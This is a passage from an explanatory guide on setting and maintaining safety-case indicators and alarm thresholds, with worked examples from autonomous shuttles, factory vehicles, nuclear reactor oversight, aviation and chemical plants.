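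Their results also include an example of the denominator problem. Segments with no recorded hard braking had slightly more crashes than those with the lowest measurable rate. Li and colleagues explain that the segments with a zero reading usually had too little traffic for the cars to record an event.

In 2007, 7,728 employees at 62 sites of a multinational manufacturer rated 12 statements about process safety. In *Leading and lagging*, Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010) compared each site's average ratings with its incidents in the year before the survey and the year after it.

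The best predictor was the rating of the statement "We do a good job of routine housekeeping at this site." Sites with higher ratings had fewer small fires in the following year (a correlation of −0.44) and fewer spills and other releases of moderate severity (−0.42). The ratings therefore account for about a fifth of the variation in small fires between sites. Ratings of how promptly a site corrected safety problems were less strongly correlated with later incidents (−0.34 and −0.29). Whether employees thought their site monitored its leading indicators adequately was almost unrelated to incidents.

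Payne and colleagues calculated 288 correlations, and 15 were statistically significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. But 14 of the 15 involved housekeeping or prompt correction, and a correlation as strong as −0.44 across 62 sites would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. The housekeeping result is therefore probably real, though the weaker correlations may not be.

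It's less clear that housekeeping gives early warning. Its correlation with small fires in the year before the survey was −0.40, almost the same as for the year after. The survey may have identified sites that have more fires every year, which managers could have learned from the previous year's fire reports. The study also couldn't test the most serious incidents, such as those causing more than $150,000 of property damage, because there were too few.

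Stronger results exist for injuries. *Predictive Validity of Safety Leading Indicators* (2016) built a statistical model of safety performance from data on 261 contractors in oil and gas construction. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.73 for recordable incidents and 0.53 for their severity, and the model also fitted data on new contractors well. This shows that leading measures can predict frequent, mostly minor harm, but not that they can predict explosions.

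The research that Bellamy and Sol reviewed had not established a link between leading indicators and major accidents, but major accidents are so rare that even a good indicator would be hard to validate against them. A developer therefore can't cite the general literature as proof that its own leading indicator predicts major accidents. It can test the indicator against the most serious outcome that happens often enough to measure, but then has to argue separately that this outcome has the same causes as major accidents.

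### When no direct measure exists

Some claims have no metric that passes all of these checks. The developer can then combine several indirect metrics, provided that they have different weaknesses. If three independent metrics each have a 50% chance of crossing their threshold when the claim is false, the chance that at least one does so is 87.5%. If all three use the same camera and fail together, the chance may still be only 50%. Combining metrics also produces more false alarms. If three independent metrics each have a 5% chance of crossing their threshold when the claim is true, the chance that at least one does so is 14%.

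People can also inspect a sample by hand. The sample should be random, because clips the system selects will leave out whatever it can't detect. The shuttle's operator could install a few fixed cameras along the road, choose hours at random, and compare everyone in the footage with the shuttle's log. This is slow, but a modest sample can reveal a large problem. After the software update in the earlier example, the shuttle misses 8% of people who stand still, so a check of 50 such people would have a 98% chance of finding at least one miss.

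The developer can also narrow the claim to what it can measure. If nobody can tell how well the shuttle detects stationary people, the operator could make it drive very slowly past the bus shelter and the smoking area, where people usually stand still. The full-speed detection claim would then cover only the stretches where people walk. The slow stretches would need their own argument, perhaps that at that speed the shuttle's bumper can stop it before it hurts anyone. Narrowing the claim helps only if the shuttle's operation changes too, since otherwise the same people face the same risk and the safety case no longer mentions them.

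If none of this is possible, the safety case should state that the claim has no indicator, why it has none, what evidence the claim relies on instead, and what would allow the developer to measure it later. For the shuttle, the entry might read: "Detection of people standing still has no indicator because the shuttle saves no clips of them. The claim relies on the staged crossings. Review when the fixed cameras are working."

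## Setting thresholds from margins and risk budgets

An indicator that tracks its claim still needs a threshold. In the staged crossings, the business-park shuttle missed 0.4 people per 1,000, and the detection claim allows 1 per 1,000. An alarm set at 0.4 would go off in about half of all months even if nothing was wrong, while with an alarm set at the limit, the claim would already be false by the time anyone investigated.

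### The test result, the limit and the alarm

Three numbers are easy to confuse when choosing a threshold:

- the tested performance, which is what the evidence showed (0.4 misses per 1,000 people);
- the required performance, which is the worst value at which the claim is still true (one miss per 1,000);
- the alarm value, which the developer chooses between the other two.

The argument margin is the gap between the tested and the required performance, here 0.6 misses per 1,000. The shuttle's miss rate can rise by that much before the claim becomes false, and the alarm value determines how much of the margin is used up before anyone is alerted.

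An alarm at 0.7 misses per 1,000 doesn't on its own fit Koopman's definition of an indicator, because that rate doesn't contradict a claim that allows one per 1,000. The developer can solve this by adding a supporting claim, such as "the miss rate is low enough for staff to respond before it reaches one in 1,000". A rate between 0.7 and one then violates the supporting claim but not the detection claim, which keeps its own threshold of one.

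The margin can also be smaller than it looks, because the test result is an estimate. A shuttle that misses 0.9 people per 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of missing four or fewer in 10,000 crossings. The true margin could therefore be 0.1 instead of 0.6. If the developer staged 100,000 crossings and counted 40 misses, then by the same reasoning the true rate would be below about 0.52 per 1,000, and the margin would be at least 0.48.

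### Why 10% above the test result can work

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy set their alarm for missed pedestrians 10% above the rate in the test results. A car that exceeds this threshold still meets the safety requirement, but the rise suggests that the tests no longer describe the car well, so it is worth investigating. Investigators may find that the car is still safe, perhaps because other sensors make up for the shortfall, or that the threshold was wrong.

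They don't give a figure for the requirement, so suppose it is four misses per 1,000 miles and the car missed two in testing. The alarm at 2.2 would then sound when only a tenth of the margin was gone. If the car had missed 3.8 in testing, the same rule of 10% above the test result would put the alarm at 4.18, and the claim would fail before the alarm sounded. A rule based on a share of the margin avoids this. An alarm halfway between the test result and the requirement would be at 3.0 in the first case and 3.9 in the second.

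An alarm threshold close to the test result also needs a lot of data. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy count misses per 1,000 miles. If the true rate is still two, any 1,000 miles has a 32% chance of three or more misses, which would cross the threshold. To cut false alarms to 5%, the operator would have to calculate the rate over about 135,000 miles at a time. An alarm at 3.0 would need only 5,000 to 6,000 miles. A large fleet can therefore use a 10% threshold, but a small one needs a wider gap or has to accept many false alarms.

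### Calculating a limit for a guided vehicle

When a claim depends on several components, engineers can work out how much each one may deteriorate. Jaradat and Punnekkat's *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime* does this for a battery-powered vehicle that carries goods around a factory where people also work. Before release, developers often have to take failure rates from a handbook or a supplier. The method sets a maximum failure rate for each monitored component, and the operator compares this limit with the failures observed in operation.

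The calculation uses a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works down to the faults that could cause it. Here the unwanted event is that the vehicle stops detecting obstacles while it is moving. This happens if the control system fails, the wiring between the battery and the control system fails, the vehicle gets stuck on a faulty or empty battery, or the signals from both of its laser sensors fail.

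Engineers add the probabilities of faults that are each sufficient to cause a failure, and multiply the probabilities of faults that must occur together. The probability of a fault within a period is almost exactly its rate times the length of the period, when that product is very small. Jaradat and Punnekkat use a period of 8,760 hours, or one year, because they assume technicians test every component once a year.

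| Single fault | Predicted rate per hour | Predicted probability in a year | Maximum probability in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control system fails | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.35 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.99 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Wiring fails | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 4.38 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.02 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Stuck on wrong battery | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 2.63 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.27 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Total | 8.4 × 10⁻¹² | 7.36 × 10⁻⁸ | |

The sensors add almost nothing to the total. Each sensor's signal has about a 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ probability of failing within the year, so the probability that both fail is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹².

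The limit for the whole vehicle is 10⁻⁷ and the predicted total is 7.36 × 10⁻⁸, which leaves a margin of 2.64 × 10⁻⁸. To find the maximum for the control system, Jaradat and Punnekkat keep every other component at its predicted value and add the whole margin to the control system's predicted 0.35 × 10⁻⁸, giving 2.99 × 10⁻⁸. Dividing by 8,760 hours gives a maximum rate of 3.41 × 10⁻¹² per hour, about 8.5 times the predicted rate. The same method gives the maxima for the other two faults.

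These figures are arithmetically correct, but the formula printed for the last step is wrong. It takes the logarithm of the probability instead of the logarithm of one minus the probability. An engineer who copied the formula would get a maximum of about 0.002 failures per hour, or one every three weeks.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

Each maximum is safe only if all the other components perform as predicted. If the three single faults all rise to just below their maxima, the total is 15.3 × 10⁻⁸, which is 53% over the limit, without triggering an alarm. Jaradat and Punnekkat record the thresholds in "safety contracts", which guarantee something if their stated assumptions hold. The contract for the whole tree guarantees a total of at most 10⁻⁷ if every component stays below its maximum, but the example above shows that this is false.

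The problem is worse for the sensors because each one backs up the other. Jaradat and Punnekkat let either sensor's probability of failure rise to 1.42% a year, about 8,000 times the predicted value. If both reached 1.42%, the probability of losing both within a year would be about one in 5,000, or 2,000 times the limit.

The calculation also appears to mix units. The limit of 10⁻⁷ comes from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, and is a limit per hour for equipment that works continuously. The predicted 7.36 × 10⁻⁸ is a probability per year, which is 8.4 × 10⁻¹² per hour, about 12,000 times below the limit. With matching units, almost the entire limit is margin, and the control system's maximum would be about 10⁻⁷ per hour instead of 3.41 × 10⁻¹².

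This error makes the threshold stricter, which sounds harmless, but the resulting threshold is impossible to test. At 3.41 × 10⁻¹² failures per hour, one control system would fail about once in 33 million years. Suppose a company runs 1,000 vehicles day and night for ten years:

- If one control system fails, the observed rate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, more than 3,000 times the maximum. The alarm therefore sounds at the first failure, whatever the true rate.
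- If none fails, the company has learned little. Control systems that were 1,000 times worse than the maximum would still have a 74% chance of ten years without a failure.

The method also calculates failure rates at 70% and 90% confidence, which could expose this problem because they stay high until the fleet has run long enough. After the ten years without a failure, the 90% figure would be 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, about 7,700 times the maximum. But the alarm compares only the observed rate with the maximum.

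With a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the same fleet would need to run for about three and a half years without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that its control systems met the limit. Before adopting any threshold, a developer should calculate how long the fleet would have to run to tell an acceptable component from an unacceptable one. If that would take centuries, the developer needs to count a more frequent event, such as faults that the backup equipment absorbed.

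### Dividing the margin among components

The remedy for the first weakness is to treat the limit as a risk budget, a total that the components share. *Safety engineering approaches and system analysis methods for autonomous mobile machinery* (Tiusanen, Malm and colleagues, 2021) describes one rule for setting the total, Minimum Endogenous Mortality. It starts from the natural death rate of children aged 5 to 15 in industrialised countries, the lowest of any age group, at about two in 10,000 a year. The rule assumes that each person faces up to 20 technical systems at once and allows each system at most 5% of that rate, or one death per 100,000 people a year. Another rule requires a new system to be at least as safe as an accepted one, which for the shuttle might be the minibus it replaces.

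Engineers then divide the total among hazards and components so that the shares add up to no more than the total. For the guided vehicle, they could divide the margin of 2.64 × 10⁻⁸ in several ways. The table keeps the published one-year figures, in units of 10⁻⁸, for easy comparison.

| Single fault | Predicted | Equal shares of the margin | Shares in proportion to the prediction | Unequal shares with a reserve |
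|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control system fails | 0.35 | 1.23 | 0.48 | 1.35 |
| Wiring fails | 4.38 | 5.26 | 5.95 | 4.88 |
| Stuck on wrong battery | 2.63 | 3.51 | 3.57 | 3.13 |
| Reserve | | | | 0.64 |
| Total | 7.36 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

With any of these divisions, all three components can reach their maxima together without exceeding the limit. Proportional shares are simple and let each fault become 36% more likely than predicted. But they give the control system the smallest allowance, although its predicted rate of one failure in 285 million years is the hardest to believe. The last column therefore gives the control system half of what remains after the reserve for causes missing from the fault tree.

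The two sensors need a joint share because a failure of one matters only in combination with a failure of the other. If the developer took 0.1 × 10⁻⁸ from the reserve for the pair, each sensor's signal could have a failure probability of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ a year. That is 17 times the prediction, which is still generous but far less than 8,000 times.

A share can turn out to be wrong. For example, the wiring may exceed its share while the battery connection never fails. The vehicle may still be within its total, and the developer could move some of the battery's allowance to the wiring. The developer should make this change openly and give a reason, because thresholds stop limiting anything if the team moves allowances after every alarm. While the team decides, an additional indicator on the sum of the observed probabilities shows whether the vehicle is still within its total.

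### Leaving time to respond

Even a correct limit is too late as an alarm if the problem grows while people respond. The alarm value has to be lower than the limit by the amount the metric could rise during the response time, which runs from the first sign of trouble until the risk is back under control:

alarm value = limit − (fastest plausible rise per week × response time in weeks)

Suppose the shuttle's cameras slowly lose sharpness, and the engineers judge that the miss rate could rise by at most 0.05 per 1,000 each week. Staff need four weeks to collect 10,000 encounters and two more to review them, find the cause and slow the shuttles down. In six weeks the rate could rise by 0.3, so the alarm should be set at 0.7 or lower.

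The alarm threshold also has to suit the amount of data available. At 0.7 misses per 1,000 encounters, the alarm sounds when staff find seven misses in 10,000 encounters. If the shuttle still misses 0.4 per 1,000, as it did in testing, the alarm has an 11% chance of sounding in any four-week period, which means a false alarm roughly every nine months. If the miss rate has reached the limit of one per 1,000, the chance is 87%.

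The same calculation can leave no workable alarm value. If the response took 12 weeks, the rate could rise by 0.6 before it was complete, so the alarm would have to be set at 0.4, which is the tested performance. The operator would then have to respond faster or improve the shuttle to gain margin. A language model developer whose safety case assumes a one-month response to failed misuse safeguards faces the same constraint.

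Subtracting the response time works only for problems that grow gradually. A software update can raise the miss rate from 0.4 to 4.8 per 1,000 overnight, and no alarm value can warn of that in advance. The operator can limit the damage by installing the update on one of its 12 shuttles first. If the new software is that bad, the fleet average rises only to 0.77. But the people who meet that shuttle face 12 times the usual risk of going undetected, so staff should review its encounters separately and daily. At that miss rate, if the shuttle meets 2,500 people in the first week, staff should expect about 12 misses, compared with one under the old software.

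### Budgets for a whole fleet

When the tolerable rate is very low, only a fleet can use up a measurable share of the budget. One example is the budget of one incident per 100 million kilometres that Koopman describes on Safe Autonomy.

Suppose a fleet of 1,000 vehicles drives 100 million kilometres a year. The table shows how many incidents would make bad luck an unlikely explanation, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% at each distance.

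| Fleet distance | Average number the budget allows | Alarm at | Chance of an alarm if the fleet is exactly on budget | Chance of an alarm if incidents are twice as frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million km | 1 | 4 | 2% | 14% |
| 500 million km | 5 | 10 | 3% | 54% |
| 1 billion km | 10 | 16 | 5% | 84% |

A fleet with twice the tolerable risk would probably not set off the alarm in its first year, and would have only a slightly better than even chance of doing so within five years. Confirming that a fleet is within budget is also slow, because 95% confidence requires 300 million kilometres without an incident.

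The operator could set a lower alarm threshold and accept more false alarms, which is reasonable if the first response is an investigation that takes little effort. Three incidents in the first year would then trigger the alarm, and a fleet exactly on its risk budget would have an 8% chance of reaching that number. The operator should read each incident report as it arrives rather than wait for a fourth incident, since one report may reveal a cause that makes counting unnecessary.

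The distance used to set the budget matters most when something has changed, such as the software version. If the fleet has driven 800 million kilometres with seven incidents, an eighth looks ordinary. But if the eighth involved a software version that had driven only 5 million kilometres, the budget for that version was 0.05 incidents, and the chance of at least one at the budgeted rate was about 5%. This is a reason to look closely, although in a fleet with many versions and regions, one will occasionally have such an incident by chance.

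### Nuclear reactors: thresholds from risk models

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sorts reactor performance into colour bands. Green means normal performance, and white, yellow and red mean increasing involvement by the regulator. One indicator is the number of unplanned scrams (rapid reactor shutdowns) per 7,000 hours of operation, or about a year at 80% capacity. According to NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), a plant becomes white above three scrams, yellow above six and red above 25.

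NRC based the upper two lines on risk, using computer models of a sample of plants to estimate how the frequency of core damage changes with the number of scrams. The yellow line is the number of scrams at which the estimated frequency rises by 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, and the red line is the number at which it rises by 10⁻⁴. NRC took the 10⁻⁵ figure from its existing guidance on permanent changes to plants, which treats a larger increase as unacceptable. For important safety systems, such as emergency power, NRC uses an index that estimates the change in core damage frequency directly, with lines at 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴.

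NRC set the threshold between green and white from past performance, so that about 95% of plants would have been green. It then used the models to check that a plant's core damage frequency would rise by less than 10⁻⁵ at this threshold. The thresholds also leave room for plants and the regulator to correct a problem before operation becomes unsafe, and NRC expects some margin to remain even in the red band.

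Setting thresholds from margins and risk budgets is the most defensible of these methods when a credible model links the metric to the harm. Such a model is expensive, and even for reactors, large changes in some indicators barely changed the estimated core damage frequency, so the NRC had to set those thresholds another way. The same number of scrams can also add more risk at one plant than at another.

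Where NRC had no risk model, its reasoning for a threshold is sometimes weak. One indicator is the percentage of emergency decisions and notifications that staff make correctly and on time in drills. NRC estimated an average success rate of 96% from inspection reports. It took the square root of 96 to get a standard deviation of 9.7 percentage points, a method it admits may not be rigorous, then subtracted this from the average and rounded up to a threshold of 90%. Chance variation is only about 1.7 points over the 120 opportunities NRC expected in two years, so a plant could become much worse than average without falling below the threshold. The 90% figure is based on the agreement of the experts who chose it, and it would be more honest to present it that way.

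Thresholds based on past performance also go out of date. NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) reports that American reactors have had about half as many scrams a year since 2020 as in the programme's first five years. The threshold of three scrams for a white rating dates from the late 1990s, so a plant can now have many more scrams than its peers and still be rated green. NRC staff considered replacing the whole set of indicators, decided that the benefits would be too small, and planned to review them one by one from January 2026. The same document proposed cuts that, with earlier changes, would reduce direct inspection hours by 38%. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records the Commission's approval in March. A loose threshold matters more when there are fewer inspections to find the problems it misses.

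### Aviation: thresholds from past variation

The *Safety Management Manual (SMM)* (2018) from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, describes how to set thresholds using only past results. An organisation takes the average of an indicator over the preceding period and adds one or more standard deviations, a measure of how much the results vary. ICAO's *Alert levels calculation* gives an example with yearly rates of 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so adding one, two or three standard deviations gives alert levels of 3.5, 4 and 4.5 for the next year.

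The method rewards erratic performance, because greater variation raises the alert levels, as ICAO's manual acknowledges. An airline with yearly rates of 5, 1, 5 and 1 has the same average of 3 but a standard deviation of 2, so its alert levels are 5, 7 and 9. NRC rejected a similar rule for its scram threshold because poor performers could distort it. If 19 plants each have one scram and the twentieth has ten, a threshold set at the average plus two standard deviations is 5.4. If the twentieth has 20 instead, the threshold rises to 10.2 for every plant. The threshold from NRC's 95% rule would stay the same, because it depends only on how many plants are above it. NRC still used the average plus one standard deviation for some less direct indicators, such as unplanned changes in power.

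Four yearly figures are also too few for a reliable standard deviation. If the results follow a normal distribution, a new result exceeds the true average by more than two true standard deviations about 2% of the time. When the airline estimates the average and standard deviation from four results, that rises to about 11%, even though its underlying performance has not changed.

The main objection to this method is that it sets alert levels without regard to what the claim needs. The levels would be the same whether a rate of 3 was excellent or intolerable. A September 2025 circular from Tanzania's aviation regulator, TCAA, shows the danger of treating the alert level as the limit. It describes the level as the line between acceptable and unacceptable trends, and deems the number of occurrences acceptable as long as the rate stays within it. On that reading, any number of incidents could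 be acceptable for an organisation with a bad enough record.

Past variation is a defensible basis for an alarm that means something has changed and should be investigated. In its 2018 manual, ICAO recommends this approach mainly for technical systems with plenty of data, such as aircraft engines, and considers it less reliable where people are a large part of the system. A safety case also needs a separate limit derived from its claim, and the developer should check that the alert level is below that limit. ICAO may have revised the manual since then. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, reported that ICAO had delayed a fifth edition to the first half of 2026.

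### Protection layers and management tolerances

Layer-of-protection analysis, which comes from the chemical industry, sets limits for several barriers against one accident. Engineers multiply the frequency of the initial fault by the probability that each barrier fails when needed. According to Tiusanen and colleagues, the engineers then compare the result with a tolerable frequency and add or improve barriers if it is too high.

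Suppose a storage tank's level gauge sticks once in ten years, and the tank starts to overfill. An operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and an automatic valve fails to close one time in 100. The tank overflows 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. If the company can tolerate an overflow once in 1,000 years, it has a tenfold margin.

Because the probabilities multiply, the company should split the factor of ten into two factors whose product is ten. With an equal split and no change in the gauge's rate, each barrier can fail about 3.2 times as often, since 3.2 × 3.2 is about ten. The limits are then 32 failures per 100 alarms for the operator and 3.2 per 100 tests for the valve. If the company gave each barrier the whole factor of ten, the operator could miss every alarm while the valve failed one time in ten, and the tank would overflow once in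 100 years.

Layer-of-protection analysis uses estimates that are accurate only to about a factor of ten, so it can't justify a threshold 10% above a prediction. It can reasonably be used to allocate risk among independent barriers that staff can test often enough to see a large change. Tiusanen and colleagues also warn that the probability of failure per demand suits barriers needed about once a year or less. Vehicles may meet at a crossing every hour, so engineers calculate failures per hour there instead. Mixing the two measures would produce the same kind of error as in the guided vehicle's calculation.

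HSE's tolerances, which managers choose themselves, are the simplest of these thresholds. A tolerance may be zero, so that even one overdue inspection is reported to senior managers, and HSE expects companies to adjust tolerances that prove too lenient or too strict. Letting managers choose is defensible when no model links the activity to an accident and the first response to a missed tolerance is to ask the maintenance team about it. A tolerance chosen this way is weaker support for a claim, because managers could choose 95% or 85% without giving a reason.

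A rough calculation can justify a threshold. Suppose the chemical storage site has 720 repairs due each year, and its safety case claims an average of no more than two leaks a year. Past records suggest that one leak a year is unrelated to late repairs, and that 2% of late repairs lead to a leak before they are completed. That leaves room for one leak a year from late repairs, which corresponds to 50 late repairs, or 7% of those due. The limit is therefore 93% on time, and a tolerance of 95% gives managers some warning. If the records later show that 4% of late repairs lead to a leak, the limit rises to 96.5% and the 95% tolerance is too lenient, even though working practices at the site have not changed.

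## Recording the trace and acting on a violation

The storage site's 95% tolerance for repairs depends on an estimate that 2% of late repairs lead to a leak. If nobody writes this down, a later manager who sees only "95%" won't know that the tolerance should change when the estimate does. Each indicator therefore needs a written record that links it to the safety case and names a person who will act on it.

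### What to record

For the business-park shuttle's missed-detection indicator, a complete record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The shuttle detects people within 12 metres, missing no more than one in 1,000. |
| Defeater | The shuttle misses more people in service than the claim allows, whatever the cause. |
| Metric and unit | Missed people per 1,000 who come within 12 metres, over the latest 10,000 encounters |
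| Data source | Footage from fixed cameras along the road, which reviewers compare with the shuttles' detection logs |
| Thresholds and reasons | 0.7, because the rate could rise by 0.3 in the six weeks staff need to respond; 1.0, because that is the limit in the claim |
| Owner | Fleet safety manager |
| System version | Detection software 4.2 with camera model B; a separate reading for each version in use |
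| Planned response | At 0.7, find the cause and slow the affected shuttles within two weeks. Above 1.0, withdraw them the same day. |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or earlier if the software, cameras or route change |

The metric includes the number of encounters because Denney and Pai define an indicator as a metric, a threshold and an exposure, meaning the period or number of events the metric covers. Without the exposure, a single miss in the first 1,000 encounters would count as a rate of one per 1,000 and set off the alarm, even though a shuttle that performs as well as it did in testing has a 33% chance of at least one miss in 1,000 encounters.

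Recording the reason for each threshold lets a successor recalculate it. If staff cut the response time from six weeks to four, the rate could rise by only 0.2 during the response, so the alarm could move to 0.8. The owner needs the authority to order the planned response, and should agree on that response before any violation, when nobody is under pressure to keep the shuttles running.

### Annotations and safety contracts

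The simplest way to attach an indicator to an argument is to annotate the claim, as Ratiu and colleagues do. An engineer who looks up the detection claim finds its indicator beside it. Denney and Pai's software tool, AdvoCATE, links indicators to claims, assumptions and safety barriers. It lists the indicators in a table, showing each in green if it meets its threshold and in red if it doesn't.

Jaradat and Punnekkat instead use safety contracts as links. The same contracts hold their calculated maximum failure rates. Each contract has an identifier, a guarantee, the assumptions behind the guarantee, and references to the matching parts of the fault tree and the safety argument.

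For the factory vehicle's control system, the guarantee is that the failure rate stays below the calculated maximum. The assumptions include a constant failure rate, installation as the manufacturer recommends, and a working environment similar to the one the original estimate was based on. The argument reference points to the claim that the predicted rate holds for this vehicle. If the control system fails too often, an engineer can follow the references to find which claim to revisit and which part of the fault tree to recalculate.

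Jaradat and Punnekkat infer that if one component's contract is broken, the contract for the whole fault tree is broken too. This inference is too strong because other components may be failing less often than predicted, so the engineer has to recalculate the total. Contracts also need careful upkeep. One sentence in their example swaps the identifiers of two contracts, and in practice that mistake could send an engineer to the wrong part of the argument.

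An annotation is enough when the metric measures what the claim is about, as it does for the shuttle's misses. A contract is worth the extra work when the metric is only indirectly related to the claim, because the engineer then needs the assumptions that connect them.

### The dynamic safety case

Traditionally, engineers expected to update a safety argument rarely. As Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, summarise this view, having to update an argument after operation means it was invalid to begin with. Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, instead proposed a safety case that engineers keep revising throughout the system's life. Their loop has four activities:

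1. Identify the sources of uncertainty in the safety case, such as the assumption that people near the shuttle walk.
2. Monitor the system and its environment for data on them, such as how fast people approach.
3. Analyse whether the data cross a threshold, and update confidence in the linked claims.
4. Respond by changing the system, its environment or the argument.

Habli's *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* gives two examples of rules, written in advance, that would automate part of the response. If traffic density exceeds the assumed level, software removes the branches of the argument that depend on that assumption. If confidence in a claim falls too low, software creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence.

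The second rule is safer than the first. Removing a branch corrects the document, but the vehicles keep operating without the branch's support, so someone also has to be alerted. Marking the branch as defeated would also be better than deleting it, because a later reader could then see what happened.

The loop is more common in research than in practice. In *Safety Case Maintenance*, Cârlan, Gallina and Soima found 26 approaches to maintaining safety cases in research published from 2000 to 2020, but reported that engineers in industry still did the work by hand. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (2025), a paper on robots that work alongside people, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues wrote that practical applications of dynamic safety cases "remain scarce".

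### How far the doubt travels

Suppose reviewers find 12 misses in the latest 10,000 encounters, a rate of 1.2 per 1,000. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy expect the operator to review at least every branch of the argument that refers to the violated indicator. Here, that means the detection claim and the top claim above it.

The owner should also search the other records for the same camera or data source, because an argument diagram doesn't show every dependency. In Kelly and McDermid's example, if engineers revise a study of how components fail, the fault tree that uses its results may change too, even if the diagram doesn't link the two.

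The indicator may be wrong, perhaps because someone chose the wrong threshold. Chance is an unlikely explanation here, because a fleet that still missed 0.4 people per 1,000 would miss 12 or more people in 10,000 encounters less than 0.1% of the time. But the reviewers may have counted people who were more than 12 metres away.

The problem may also be local. Suppose nine of the 12 misses involved shuttle 4, which met 800 of the 10,000 people. It missed 11 people per 1,000 and the other shuttles missed 0.3 per 1,000, so the fault is probably in that vehicle. Weaker patterns can easily arise by chance. If 12 misses were spread at random over 12 equally busy shuttles, there would be a 69% chance that at least one shuttle had three or more.

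Kelly and McDermid give rules for tracing a doubt through the argument. A doubt about evidence or a claim spreads to the claims that rely on it. A doubt about an assumption also spreads to everything beneath the claim the assumption is attached to. The rules are deliberately pessimistic, so an engineer has to decide which of the possible effects are real. If staff start riding scooters, for example, the brake tests remain valid, but the staged crossings may not be, because a shuttle that reliably detects walkers may be worse at detecting scooter riders. Cârlan and colleagues found that most automated approaches also flag more of the argument than a change affects.

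A doubt about one piece of evidence can affect some of the claims above it without affecting the top claim of the safety case. In Kelly and McDermid's example, a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor must respond within five seconds. Code analysis gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. Engineers then find a flaw in the analysis tool.

The test result still supports the five-second claim, and the margin of 2.6 seconds gives some protection if the tests missed the slowest case. Kelly and McDermid compare such a margin to a car's crumple zone, but they suggest rerunning the analysis with a corrected tool because the argument is weaker when only the tests support it. If the new analysis gave 2.9 seconds, engineers would correct the old figure and leave the claims above it unchanged.

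### Rebutting a violation

Under Koopman's definition on Safe Autonomy, a violation falsifies the claim. Ratiu and colleagues also treat every violation as a defect in the safety case, but Hawkins and Ryan Conmy let the operator answer one with a documented rebuttal, for example that the violation happened in conditions unlikely to recur.

Much of this disagreement comes from where each side sets the threshold. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's alarm, like the shuttle's at 0.7, goes off before performance reaches the required limit, so an operator who investigates can reasonably conclude that the claim still holds.

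If the measured figure is above 1.0, the operator can keep the detection claim only by showing that the measurement is wrong or that the excess is due to chance. Accepting the figure but arguing that the shuttle is safe anyway, perhaps because its bumper would stop it in time, means giving up the detection claim. The new argument may be good, but it has to replace the old one in the safety case, with its own evidence and indicators.

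A lack of accidents is usually weak evidence for a rebuttal, although Hawkins and Ryan Conmy accept the absence of significant incidents as a possible ground. If the shuttles hit one in every 1,000 people they fail to detect, a fleet that fails to detect 12 people a month still has an 87% chance of going a year without a collision.

Denney and Pai use the term practical drift for a series of reasonable-looking decisions that can add up to a serious risk. Their example is an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a runway as it taxis. If the markings are obscured, a safeguard is supposed to disengage the camera system. To save time on the runway, the operator lets the aircraft stray further before the safeguard acts. By the original standard, the safeguard then fails in four of ten taxi operations.

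The estimated probability that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. The risk category is still "low", so a rebuttal based on the category would succeed even though the risk has risen by 49%. The operator then relaxes the emergency braking as well, which raises the probability to 24 in 100,000. This is 15 times the original figure and breaches the approved safety target, possibly before any aircraft has run off the runway.

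The numbers are only illustrative. In testing, the safeguard failed 8 times out of 32, and at that rate a run of ten would include at least four failures about 22% of the time. But the example supports two protections against bad rebuttals. The operator should keep counting failures by the original standard after relaxing a safeguard, as Denney and Pai insist, and should compare the current risk with the approved level rather than with last month's risk.

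Kelly and McDermid also recommend recording the justification when an engineer decides that a change has no impact on part of the argument. A rebuttal needs at least as much documentation, and the operator should treat it as a claim that can be defeated. If the rebuttal is that low sun on a wet road caused the misses and is rare, someone should count how often those conditions occur, and the rebuttal should lapse if they become common. Someone with no stake in keeping the shuttles running should approve the rebuttal.

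### Responses in order of severity

Ratiu and colleagues match the response to the increase in risk. From mildest to most severe, the options for the shuttle are:

1. Revise the argument or the indicator and leave the operation alone. This is acceptable only if the risk is still within its limit.
2. Maintain the shuttles more often, for example by calibrating the cameras every month.
3. Increase the safety margin, usually by reducing speed.
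4. Restrict where or when the shuttles run.
5. Withdraw the affected shuttles.
6. Withdraw the whole fleet.

Engineers may also change the software or its training data, but this takes time, so the operator often needs a restriction in the meantime. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy advise continuing to monitor and updating the safety case for that period, with the restriction stated at the top of the argument.

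The response also has to suit the cause. Halving the shuttle's speed to 2.5 metres per second works well against scooters. With the same brakes, the shuttle would stop in about 1.2 seconds and 2 metres while a scooter covers 7.2 metres, so the two can't meet if they start 12 metres apart. But a shuttle that never detects a person won't brake for them at any speed. Slowing down makes such a collision less severe and gives the person more time to move away, but it doesn't make the detection claim true again.

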